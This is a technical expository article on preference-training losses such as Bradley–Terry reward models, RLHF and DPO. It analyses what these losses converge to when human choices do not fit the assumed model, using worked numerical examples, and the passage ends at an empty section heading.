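# Judging preference training losses when the assumed model of human choice is wrong

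## What a preference loss assumes about human choice

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and adjust the model to produce more of what people chose. They use it for qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as tone, clarity or tact. A loss function uses the recorded preferences to assign a number to each possible setting of the model's parameters, and training searches for a setting where that number is low. Most preference losses come from the same statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, which human choices do not follow exactly. Anyone choosing a loss, or judging a language model trained with one, therefore needs to know what training produces when the model of choice is wrong.

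*Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training with human feedback gives a typical comparison. Two language models receive the same prompt for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One writes about a fish who finds an ocean in her heart, and the other about a fish with three seconds of memory, for whom every lap of the bowl feels new. An annotator reads both poems and picks one. Some interfaces also let the annotator grade the strength of the preference or declare a tie, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the answer to a chosen and a rejected response before training. Each record then holds a prompt $x$, a winner $y^w$ and a loser $y^l$.

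Annotators may disagree about which of two responses is better, so the labels reflect a probability. The *preference probability* $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ for the prompt $x$. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from this probability because the comparison data define it regardless of how the annotators made their choices. It is a further hypothesis that each response has a quality score.

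### The Bradley–Terry model

The hypothesis runs as follows. Each response has a score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so adding ten to all of that prompt's scores doesn't change the probabilities. The function $\sigma$ that turns a score difference into a probability is called the *link function*, and in this model it is logistic.

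Ernst Zermelo used the Bradley-Terry model for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to arrive at it. One assumes that an annotator perceives each response's score plus some random error and picks the response with the larger total. The distribution of the errors determines the link. Gumbel errors produce the logistic curve, while Gaussian errors produce the slightly different probit curve of the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models usually look very similar in practice.

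Another route to the Bradley–Terry model, which I. J. Good took in 1955, assumes that the odds of $a$ beating $b$, times the odds of $b$ beating $c$, always equal the odds of $a$ beating $c$. In logarithms, this means that the *log-odds* $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ add along any chain of responses. This assumption is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry log-odds are score differences, which add along a chain because the intermediate scores cancel. Conversely, if log-odds add, we can give any response $y_0$ a score of zero and set every other response's score to its log-odds of beating $y_0$. These scores then reproduce all the remaining preference probabilities.

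Bradley–Terry makes a strong assumption about human choice. Ten responses to one prompt have 45 pairwise preference probabilities, and the model has to match them all with nine free scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general counts for $n$ responses as $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities and $n-1$ free scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity first among the model's assumptions: if $y_1$ beats $y_2$ and $y_2$ beats $y_3$, then $y_1$ beats $y_3$. Transitivity determines only which response wins, but the model's additive log-odds also determine by how much.

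Pukdee and colleagues prove that preference probabilities always fit Bradley–Terry when a developer makes the training pairs synthetically, drawing each winner from a "good" generator $p_+$ and each loser, independently, from a "bad" generator $p_-$. The score is then $\log\big(p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x)\big)$. This guarantee does not extend to pairs judged by people, such as comparisons of goldfish poems.

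### From the model to the losses

Fitting the scores is ordinary maximum likelihood. Let a network with parameters $\phi$ compute the scores $r_\phi$. Under the model, the probability of the label on record $i$ is $\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^w) - r_\phi(x_i,y_i^l)\big)$. Multiply these probabilities over $n$ records, take the logarithm, change the sign and divide by $n$, and the reward-model loss appears:

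$$L_R(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^w) - r_\phi(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

A record on which the winner's score leads by 2 adds 0.13 to the sum. One on which it trails by 2 adds 2.13.

In two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers first fit this reward model and then train the *policy*, the language model regarded as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. For each prompt the second stage maximizes

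$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero only when the two are identical. The number $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy.

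Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the second stage. Define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A line of algebra turns the objective above into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The policy $\pi$ enters only through the first term, and that term is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the optimum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

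$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels from any score difference. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, substitute into the reward-model loss, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^w \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^w \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^l \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^l \mid x_i)}\right).$$

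There is no longer a separate reward model. The score of a response is $\beta$ times the log of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The assumption about human choice remains, and the derivation adds another by optimizing over all possible distributions of responses.

### Losses as M-estimators

Both losses share a form. Each comparison contributes one term, which depends on that comparison and on the parameters, and training minimizes the average:

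$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(z_i;\theta), \qquad z_i = (x_i, y_i^w, y_i^l).$$

Statisticians call an estimate of this kind an *M-estimator*, where the M stands for "maximum likelihood-type"; Peter Huber proposed the class in 1964. The sample mean is the simplest case, with $\rho = (z-\theta)^2$. The definition doesn't require $\rho$ to come from a correct model, or from any model. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic term with a squared one, also produces an M-estimator. In two-stage RLHF, the fitted reward model is the M-estimator, and the final policy is a function of it.

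The classification is useful because M-estimators have a general theory. As comparisons accumulate, the average loss approaches its expected value under the real labelling process, and under fairly mild conditions the minimizer of the average approaches the minimizer of that expected value. This holds even if no parameter setting reproduces the true preference probabilities, in which case statisticians call the limit the pseudo-true parameter. The theory applies only to the minimizer, and a training run that stops early may end some way from it.

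### Three ways to be wrong

*Misspecification* means that the fitted model cannot express the true preference probabilities. It arises in three ways with preference losses.

The first is a *wrong link*. Each response has a score, and the higher-scored response wins more often as the gap grows, but its chance of winning follows some curve other than the logistic one. For example, if annotators click at random on a tenth of the comparisons, a response wins about 5% of the time even when its score is far below the other's. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, treats the link as entirely unknown because a wrong one can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy.

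In other cases there is *no common score*, meaning that no assignment of one number per response fits the choice probabilities, whatever the link. Preferences may cycle, as when three equally large groups of annotators rank three poems $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$. Then $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each with probability 2/3. People may also differ without producing a cycle. If two groups each follow Bradley–Terry exactly but with different scores, their averaged choice probabilities do not in general follow Bradley–Terry.

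The remaining failure, a *restricted policy class*, comes from the language model rather than from how people choose. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses, so it cannot represent every distribution that the DPO derivation allows. In the paper's smallest example, the reference policy is uniform, and a policy with one parameter $\theta$ gives three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The third response's score is therefore always halfway between the other two, even though its true reward is the lowest of the three.

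A developer can fix a restricted policy class by using a larger network, but this does not help when the preferences have no Bradley–Terry scores. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for such preferences, the achievable loss stays a fixed distance from the ideal at any network size, provided that the true and fitted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. More labels do not remove that distance either.

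### A running example

Take one prompt and three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with these true preference probabilities:

| Comparison | Preference probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| $b$ over $c$ | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| $a$ over $c$ | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Majorities order the responses $a$, $b$, $c$, with no cycle anywhere. Yet no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce the three numbers. The log-odds of $a$ over $c$ would have to be 0.20 + 2.94 = 3.14, which means a preference probability of 0.96, and the true figures are 0.41 and 0.60. (The discrepancy, 2.74, is the *curl* of the log-odds around this triangle of responses.)

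A failure of additivity may only mean that the link is wrong. Annotators who follow the probit curve, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, produce log-odds of 1.67 for each neighbouring pair and 3.76 for the outer pair, where additivity requires 3.34. But in the example of $a$, $b$ and $c$, no increasing link that gives 0.5 at a tie can fit the choices. Since $a$ beats $b$ more than half the time, $a$ must have the higher score. It therefore leads $c$ by more than $b$ does, and would have to beat $c$ with a probability above 0.95. Fang and colleagues describe this requirement, strong stochastic transitivity, as a crucial property of a broad family of score-difference models. The example breaks it by a wide margin and so belongs under "no common score".

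Such numbers can arise even when every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose that 55% of annotators rank the responses $a,b,c$, another 35% rank them $b,c,a$, and the remaining 10% split evenly between $b,a,c$ and $c,b,a$. Together, these rankings give exactly the probabilities in the table. Response $a$ is divisive, ranked first by 55% and last by 40%, while $b$ is never ranked last. It is not obvious whether a language model should favour $a$ or $b$, and the choice of loss determines which it favours, often without anyone having decided the question.

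### Judging a loss whose assumptions fail

Even when no scores fit human choices, the minimizer still converges to something, so a developer can judge the loss by what it estimates and whether that is worth having. The first step is to find the *limit*, which is the set of scores for $a$, $b$ and $c$ that the loss would produce with unlimited data.

The limit can also rank two responses in the opposite order from most annotators. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a three-item example of this kind, with log-odds of $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C. When all pairs carry equal weight and $\varepsilon$ is small, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of about $8\varepsilon/3$ and B about $10\varepsilon/3$, relative to C. B therefore ranks above A, although most annotators prefer A to B.

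The KL-regularized optimum depends on the size of score differences as well as their order, and a small $\beta$ magnifies those differences. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a score lead of 0.20 multiplies the relative probability of two responses by about 7, and a lead of 2.94 multiplies it by about six trillion. These factors apply to the reference policy's probabilities, so a response can become more likely relative to another and still be the less likely of the two, as Wills and colleagues point out for DPO.

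The *comparison frequencies*, meaning how often each pair of responses goes to annotators, also matter. If the model is right, they affect only the precision of the estimate, but if it is wrong, they can change the value the estimate converges to. In the one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. When comparisons between the first and third dominate the data, DPO raises the first response above the second, which is the best. A dataset made up mostly of comparisons between the first and second would push the parameter the other way, even though annotators choose the same way in both datasets.

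The last property is *honest error bars*. The textbook formula for the uncertainty of a maximum likelihood estimate assumes that the model is correct, and when it isn't, the intervals can be too narrow or too wide. The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is doubtful when one annotator with settled tastes has labelled several hundred of them.

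## What the fitted model converges to

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits Berk and Huber with showing independently that an estimate from a misspecified model still converges to a limit. Huber's 1967 result covers M-estimators in general. White also asked whether that limit means anything, which has no general answer because the limit may or may not equal the quantity the model was meant to estimate.

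Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) uses the exponential distribution as an example. The maximum likelihood estimate of its rate is one over the sample mean. If the model is fitted to waiting times of any kind, this estimate converges to one over the true average wait as the sample grows without limit. The limit is called the pseudo-true parameter. The fitted model then gives the correct average wait even if the waits are nothing like exponential. Its estimate of how often a wait exceeds an hour can be badly off, because that depends on the shape of the distribution.

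*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) considers a learner who sees pairs of values from an unknown distribution, with a label on each pair that always favours the more probable value. The learner fits the distribution's parameter with a loss that includes the usual logistic term, although the labels have none of the noise that the logistic link assumes. The estimate still converges, but ordinary regularity conditions don't guarantee that its limit is the true parameter. The limit is the true parameter for Gaussian distributions with known covariance and for Laplace distributions with known scale.

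### Conditions for a limit

Write $\hat L_n(\theta)$ for the average loss over $n$ comparisons and $L(\theta)$ for its expected value under the real labelling process. *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, a 1994 handbook chapter by Newey and McFadden, gives the standard theorem. The minimizer $\hat\theta$ of $\hat L_n$ converges in probability to the minimizer $\theta^*$ of $L$ under four conditions:

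- $L$ has a unique minimizer.
- The parameter set is compact, which for ordinary parameter vectors means closed and bounded.
- $L$ is continuous.
- $\hat L_n$ converges to $L$ *uniformly*, so that the largest gap between them anywhere in the parameter set shrinks to zero.

The proof is short. Wait until the two functions lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other everywhere. Then

$$L(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \hat L_n(\hat\theta)+\varepsilon \;\le\; \hat L_n(\theta^*)+\varepsilon \;\le\; L(\theta^*)+2\varepsilon,$$

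where the middle step holds because $\hat\theta$ minimizes $\hat L_n$. The estimate's expected loss is therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Now draw any small neighbourhood around $\theta^*$. Outside it, the first three conditions keep $L$ above its minimum by some fixed margin. Once $2\varepsilon$ is smaller than that margin, the estimate has to be inside the neighbourhood. Newey and McFadden call $\theta^*$ the true parameter, but their proof uses only the fact that it is the unique optimum, so the argument works just as well for a wrong model.

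Free scores, with a separate adjustable score for each response, satisfy these conditions easily. Only score differences affect the loss, so one response's score can be fixed at zero. If every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the compared pairs connect all the responses into one network, the expected logistic loss is strictly convex and grows without limit as the scores move apart. It therefore has exactly one minimizer, at finite scores. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* likewise notes that the likelihood stays strictly concave however badly the preferences violate Bradley–Terry. If the network splits into two unconnected parts, all the scores in one part can rise together without changing the loss, so the minimizer is no longer unique.

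A neural network has no unique minimizer, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the parameters but not the scores. The proof then shows only that the estimate approaches the set of minimizers. This is harmless if all the minimizers give the same score differences, but they may not when the model of choice is wrong, because two quite different scoring functions can then fit people's choices equally well.

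Compactness fails too when nothing limits the size of the weights. If one response wins every comparison in the training set, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises, so a flexible enough network has no finite optimum. The response's final score depends on when training stops, or on a penalty the developer adds to keep the weights small.

Uniform convergence requires a lot of data relative to the model's flexibility. White's later monograph extends the theory to dependent and heterogeneous data, and Shalizi's review notes its emphasis on uniform laws of large numbers. A network with billions of parameters can memorize the labels on a hundred thousand comparisons. Its training loss then approaches zero, but its expected loss cannot fall below the level set by annotators' disagreement. The gap between the two losses is large at the parameters that training selects, and testing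 on held-out comparisons reveals the gap without closing it.

The theorem also concerns the global minimum. Newey and McFadden warn that the gradient can be zero at many points, and cite the Cauchy distribution, whose likelihood has many stationary points for the location even in large samples. They recommend starting the search from several places and keeping the best result, which takes a lot of compute for a language model. The theorem still holds when optimization is inexact, provided that the gap between the training loss at the estimate and the minimum shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

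### The closest Bradley–Terry model

For the logistic loss, the expected loss has a form that makes its minimizer easy to interpret. Take one pair of responses, let $p$ be the preference probability for the first, and let $q$ be the probability that the fitted model gives it. A fraction $p$ of the labels favour the first response and cost $-\log q$ each. The others cost $-\log(1-q)$. The expected loss on this pair is

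$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) \;=\; H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

and $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of the label, which is the loss of a model that knows $p$ exactly. Let $w_{ij}$ be the fraction of comparisons that pit response $i$ against response $j$. Averaging over pairs gives

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,H(p_{ij})+\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,q_{ij}(\theta)\big).$$

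The first sum doesn't depend on the parameters, so minimizing the loss means minimizing the second. Pukdee and colleagues prove this decomposition for any distribution of prompts and response pairs. With unlimited data, minimizing the logistic loss gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to human choices in KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair is compared. Statisticians call this a *KL projection*. The result also holds for DPO when the policy can represent every distribution over responses, because each set of score differences then corresponds to some policy. If the policy class is smaller, the projection is onto a smaller set of Bradley–Terry models.

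KL divergence penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If annotators split evenly and the model predicts 0.95, the divergence is 0.83. If annotators choose one response 95% of the time and the model predicts an even split, the divergence is 0.49. When the model can't match the annotators' choice rates on every pair, this asymmetry pushes it towards moderate predictions.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that as preferences weaken and all the log-odds approach zero, the fit approaches a weighted least-squares fit of score differences to log-odds. Each pair's contribution to the divergence is then roughly its comparison frequency times one eighth of the squared difference between its true and fitted log-odds.

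The decomposition also shows why a developer can't measure misspecification from the training loss, which combines it with annotators' disagreement into a single total. In the running example, with equal comparison frequencies and unlimited data, the lowest logistic loss the model can reach is 0.579. Of that, 0.520 comes from annotators' disagreement, which no model could remove, and 0.059 comes from misspecification.

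### Predicted wins equal observed wins

The minimizer for free scores has a property that explains much of its behaviour. Give each response $i$ a score $s_i$, so that $q_{ij}=\sigma(s_i-s_j)$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and differentiating the expected loss with respect to $s_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=\sum_{j\ne i} w_{ij}\big[\sigma(s_i-s_j)-p_{ij}\big].$$

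At the minimum this is zero for every response, and therefore

$$\sum_{j\ne i} w_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\sum_{j\ne i} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The left side is the fraction of all comparisons that the model predicts response $i$ will win, and the right side is the fraction in which annotators choose it. The fitted model matches every response's total wins, much as the fitted exponential matches the average wait, but it can still be wrong about every individual pair.

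Suppose that each pair in the running example makes up a third of the data. Over one comparison of each pair, the expected number of wins is 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15 for $a$, 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 for $b$, and 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 for $c$. Solving the equations numerically with $c$'s score fixed at zero gives scores of about 1.06 for $a$ and 1.43 for $b$. So $b$ has the highest score, although a majority of annotators prefers $a$ to each of the others.

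Now suppose 80% of the comparisons are between $a$ and $b$, and the other two pairs make up 10% each. The people are the same and both datasets are unlimited, but the scores become about 1.29 for $a$ and 1.18 for $b$, so $a$ leads.

| Comparison | Annotators | Fit, equal frequencies | Fit, 80% $a$ against $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| $b$ over $c$ | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
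| $a$ over $c$ | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

When all pairs are compared equally often, every entry is off by the same amount, 0.14. If the model underestimates $a$'s wins against $b$, it must overestimate $a$'s wins against $c$ by the same number to keep $a$'s total right, and the same holds for $b$ and $c$. So with three responses, the size of a pair's error times its frequency is the same for every pair. The second dataset has eight times as many comparisons of $a$ with $b$ as of either other pair, so the error on that pair is one eighth as large, about 0.02 against 0.18. Developers who collect more comparisons of one pair are in effect choosing to put more of the model's error on the other pairs.

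The order flips when comparisons of $a$ with $b$ reach about 64% of the data, if the other two pairs share the rest equally. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy for the first set of scores makes the ratio of $b$'s probability to $a$'s about 42 times what it is under the reference policy. The optimal policy for the second set makes the ratio of $a$'s probability to $b$'s about 3 times its reference value.

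### The order of weighted win rates

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, identify what determines the order in a common case. Suppose that both responses in each comparison come independently from one distribution $D$, as they do when a developer samples twice from the same language model. Comparisons of $y$ with $y'$ then occur in proportion to $D(y)D(y')$. Substitute this into the condition on wins, cancel the common factor $D(y)$, and the result is

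$$\sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)=\sum_{y'} D(y')\,p(y\succ y').$$

(Each sum now includes $y'=y$, which contributes the same half-win to both sides.) The right-hand side is the *weighted win rate* of $y$, also called the normalized Borda count. It is the chance that a random annotator prefers $y$ to a response from $D$. For the left-hand side, define

$$F(t)=\sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(t-s(y')\big).$$

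This function increases with $t$ and is the same for every response. Since $F(s(y))$ equals the weighted win rate of $y$, a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Shirali and colleagues adapted the result from earlier work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. For DPO, the order applies to the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, not to the policy's probability itself.

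This holds for both fits of the running example. Equal frequencies correspond to drawing each response a third of the time, which gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ weighted win rates of 0.55, 0.63 and 0.32. The uneven frequencies correspond to drawing $a$ and $b$ each eight times as often as $c$, which gives rates of 0.53, 0.50 and 0.24. $b$ falls below $a$ because most of its advantage came from beating $c$ 95% of the time, and $c$ is seldom the opponent in the second dataset.

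The independence condition matters because it makes every response face the same mix of opponents. Without it, raw win rates also reflect which opponents each response meets, though the Bradley–Terry fit can correct for this when its assumptions hold. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds exactly for three responses with scores of 3.5, 3 and 0. The first response meets only the second, and 90% of the data compares the second with the third. The first wins 62% of its comparisons and the second wins 90%, but the fit still recovers the true scores and ranks the first highest.

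Small changes in $D$ can reverse the order. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the annotators score three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other half score them 3, 9 and 4. Each half follows Bradley–Terry. The first two responses are almost tied head to head, and the first does slightly better against the third. If the first two appear equally often, raising the third's share from 2% to 4% moves the first response above the second.

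They also applied the calculation to a Pew Research Center survey question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers as the responses, estimated rewards for three political groups, and computed the weighted win rates. Moving a fifth of the probability in the distribution of alternatives changed which answer came first. The test is constructed, since nobody trained a model on those answers, but it shows that the effect can occur with real preferences.

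### Pairs that nobody compared

Most pairs of responses have a comparison frequency of zero, because language models can produce far more responses than annotators can compare. Pukdee and colleagues guarantee that the logistic loss recovers the true preference probabilities when those probabilities fit Bradley–Terry, but only for pairs that appear in the data.

If the data omit any one pair from the running example, Bradley–Terry fits the other two perfectly, because three scores can match any two log-odds. Without comparisons of $a$ with $b$, the scores are 0.41 for $a$, 2.94 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The model then predicts that $a$ beats $b$ about 7% of the time, but the true rate is 55%. The loss on the collected pairs would not reveal this error, even on held-out labels.

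Even when the assumed model is right, thinly connected comparisons make the estimates worse. Pukdee and colleagues measure *connectivity* by comparing how much two scoring functions differ on the training pairs with how much they differ on the responses of interest. They trained small neural networks on synthetic preferences over 16 items, varying the losing responses from very easy to very hard to beat. Both extremes produced low connectivity, and accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, and increasing connectivity did not help when the true score gaps were small.

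### How far small errors can carry the answer

The running example is far from Bradley–Terry, which leaves open whether a slightly wrong model gives only slightly wrong scores. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this question for demonstrations, where a learner watches a person act and infers the reward by maximum likelihood under an assumed model of behaviour.

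Hong and colleagues first show that, when actions are continuous, a small error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model, any dataset and any tolerance above zero, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in KL divergence, for every state and reward, and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the dataset. Yet the squared error of the inferred reward parameters exceeds half its largest possible value. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the observed actions. They consider it adversarial and unlikely in practice, because actions almost identical to the observed ones would have to be very improbable.

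A smoothness condition rules such cases out. Suppose that the log-probability of each action, under both the true and the assumed model, is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downward at a rate of at least $c>0$ everywhere. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big),$$

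where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter, $\theta^*$ the true one, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model of behaviour and $\pi^*$ the real behaviour. The bound is linear in the divergence, but it limits the squared error. A hundredfold improvement in the human model guarantees only a tenfold reduction in the bound on the error itself.

Roughly, the condition requires that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it. In their experiments with gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, which included simulated biases and real human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

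*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Bradley–Terry comparisons when the learner must estimate a state it can't fully observe. Its bound on the reward error has one term that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, one that grows linearly with the error in the estimated state, and one for regularization. Stronger regularization reduces the second term and increases the third.

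Both results assume there is a true reward to measure the error against. They can therefore reassure a developer whose link or inputs are slightly wrong, but they don't apply to the running example, where no common score exists.

The constant $c$ also matters. The log-likelihood of one Bradley–Terry comparison has curvature of magnitude $q(1-q)$ in the score difference, which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0099 when $q=0.99$. Near-certain preferences therefore weaken this kind of guarantee by a factor of about 25, and the same factor appears when a model predicts other pairs from them.

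Suppose that the model infers how $a$ fares against $c$ from their comparisons with $b$. (The probabilities here are new, not those of the running example.) Bradley–Terry log-odds add, so

$$\log\frac{p_{ac}}{1-p_{ac}}=\log\frac{p_{ab}}{1-p_{ab}}+\log\frac{p_{bc}}{1-p_{bc}}.$$

Hold $p_{bc}$ fixed and differentiate. The derivative of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$\frac{dp_{ac}}{dp_{ab}}=\frac{p_{ac}(1-p_{ac})}{p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})}.$$

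When $p_{ab}=0.99$ and $p_{ac}=0.5$, $a$ and $c$ are two good responses that each beat the poor response $b$ 99% of the time. The derivative of the predicted $p_{ac}$ with respect to $p_{ab}$ is then about 25, with $c$'s win rate against $b$ held fixed. If $a$'s win rate against $b$ falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the predicted probability that $a$ beats $c$ drops from 0.50 to 0.33.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty. Their result covers any smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing link that runs from 0 to 1, so replacing the logistic curve with the probit doesn't avoid it. In their example, one response beats a second with probability 0.99 in the data, and the second beats a third with probability 0.02. Two training runs reproduce the second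 figure exactly but learn 0.9999 and 0.9801 for the first. They then give probabilities of 0.995 and 0.50 that the first response beats the third. (The paper prints 0.96 for the larger figure, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

Direct comparisons of $a$ and $c$ reduce the problem, because the model is then fitted to their results as well. In the running example with all three pairs equally frequent, raising the preference for $b$ over $c$ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases that pair's log-odds by 1.65. But the score of $b$ rises by only 0.16, and the fitted chance that $a$ beats $c$ rises from 0.74 to 0.76.

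## When scores exist but the choice curve is wrong

A wrong link is the mildest failure of the Bradley–Terry model. The preference probability is then

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = G\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),$$

where $G$ is an increasing curve with $G(d)+G(-d)=1$. The developer doesn't know $G$ and fits the logistic curve instead.

The probit curve is one example, and label flips produce another. Suppose that annotators follow Bradley–Terry, but misclicks reverse each recorded label with probability $e$. A response that leads by $d$ then wins on the record with probability

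$$(1-e)\,\sigma(d)+e\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)=e+(1-2e)\,\sigma(d).$$

This curve stays between $e$ and $1-e$ however large the lead in score. If annotators click at random on a tenth of the comparisons, $e=0.05$. The true noise rate may be much higher. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, are noise.

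Some noise leaves the shape of the link unchanged. Im and Li also model uncertain annotators, who choose with probability $\sigma(d/\omega)$ for some $\omega>1$. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, with every score divided by $\omega$.

### The order survives but the gaps change

When both responses in each comparison come independently from the same distribution, free scores rank responses by weighted win rate. If $G$ is strictly increasing, a response with a higher true score wins more often against every opponent, so its weighted win rate is higher. The fit therefore ranks the responses correctly.

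When responses are not drawn independently, the fit can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose four responses have scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and the flip rate is 5%. Annotators compare the first response only with the last, the second only with the third, and the third also with the last. With unlimited data, the fit puts the first response 2.82 above the last. It puts the second 1.68 above the third and the third 1.68 above the last, so the second is 3.36 above the last and wrongly ranks above the first. The error can't be detected from the loss because the fitted model reproduces all three collected win rates exactly.

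The example works because flips shrink one large gap more than two smaller ones. The table gives the fitted gap between two responses that annotators compare only with each other.

| True score gap | Fitted gap, 5% flips | Fitted gap, probit choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 3.76 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 6.61 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 10.36 |

When 5% of labels are flipped, the fitted gap can't exceed 2.94, the log-odds of 0.95. Probit choice instead stretches large gaps more than small ones.

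The running example has no common score, so it can't show the effect of a wrong link alone. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ instead have true scores of 5, 4 and 0, the flip rate stays at 5%, and all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted scores are about 3.20, 2.40 and 0. The order is right, but the gap between $a$ and $b$ shrinks by 20% and the gap between $b$ and $c$ by 40%.

### When a different β repairs the policy

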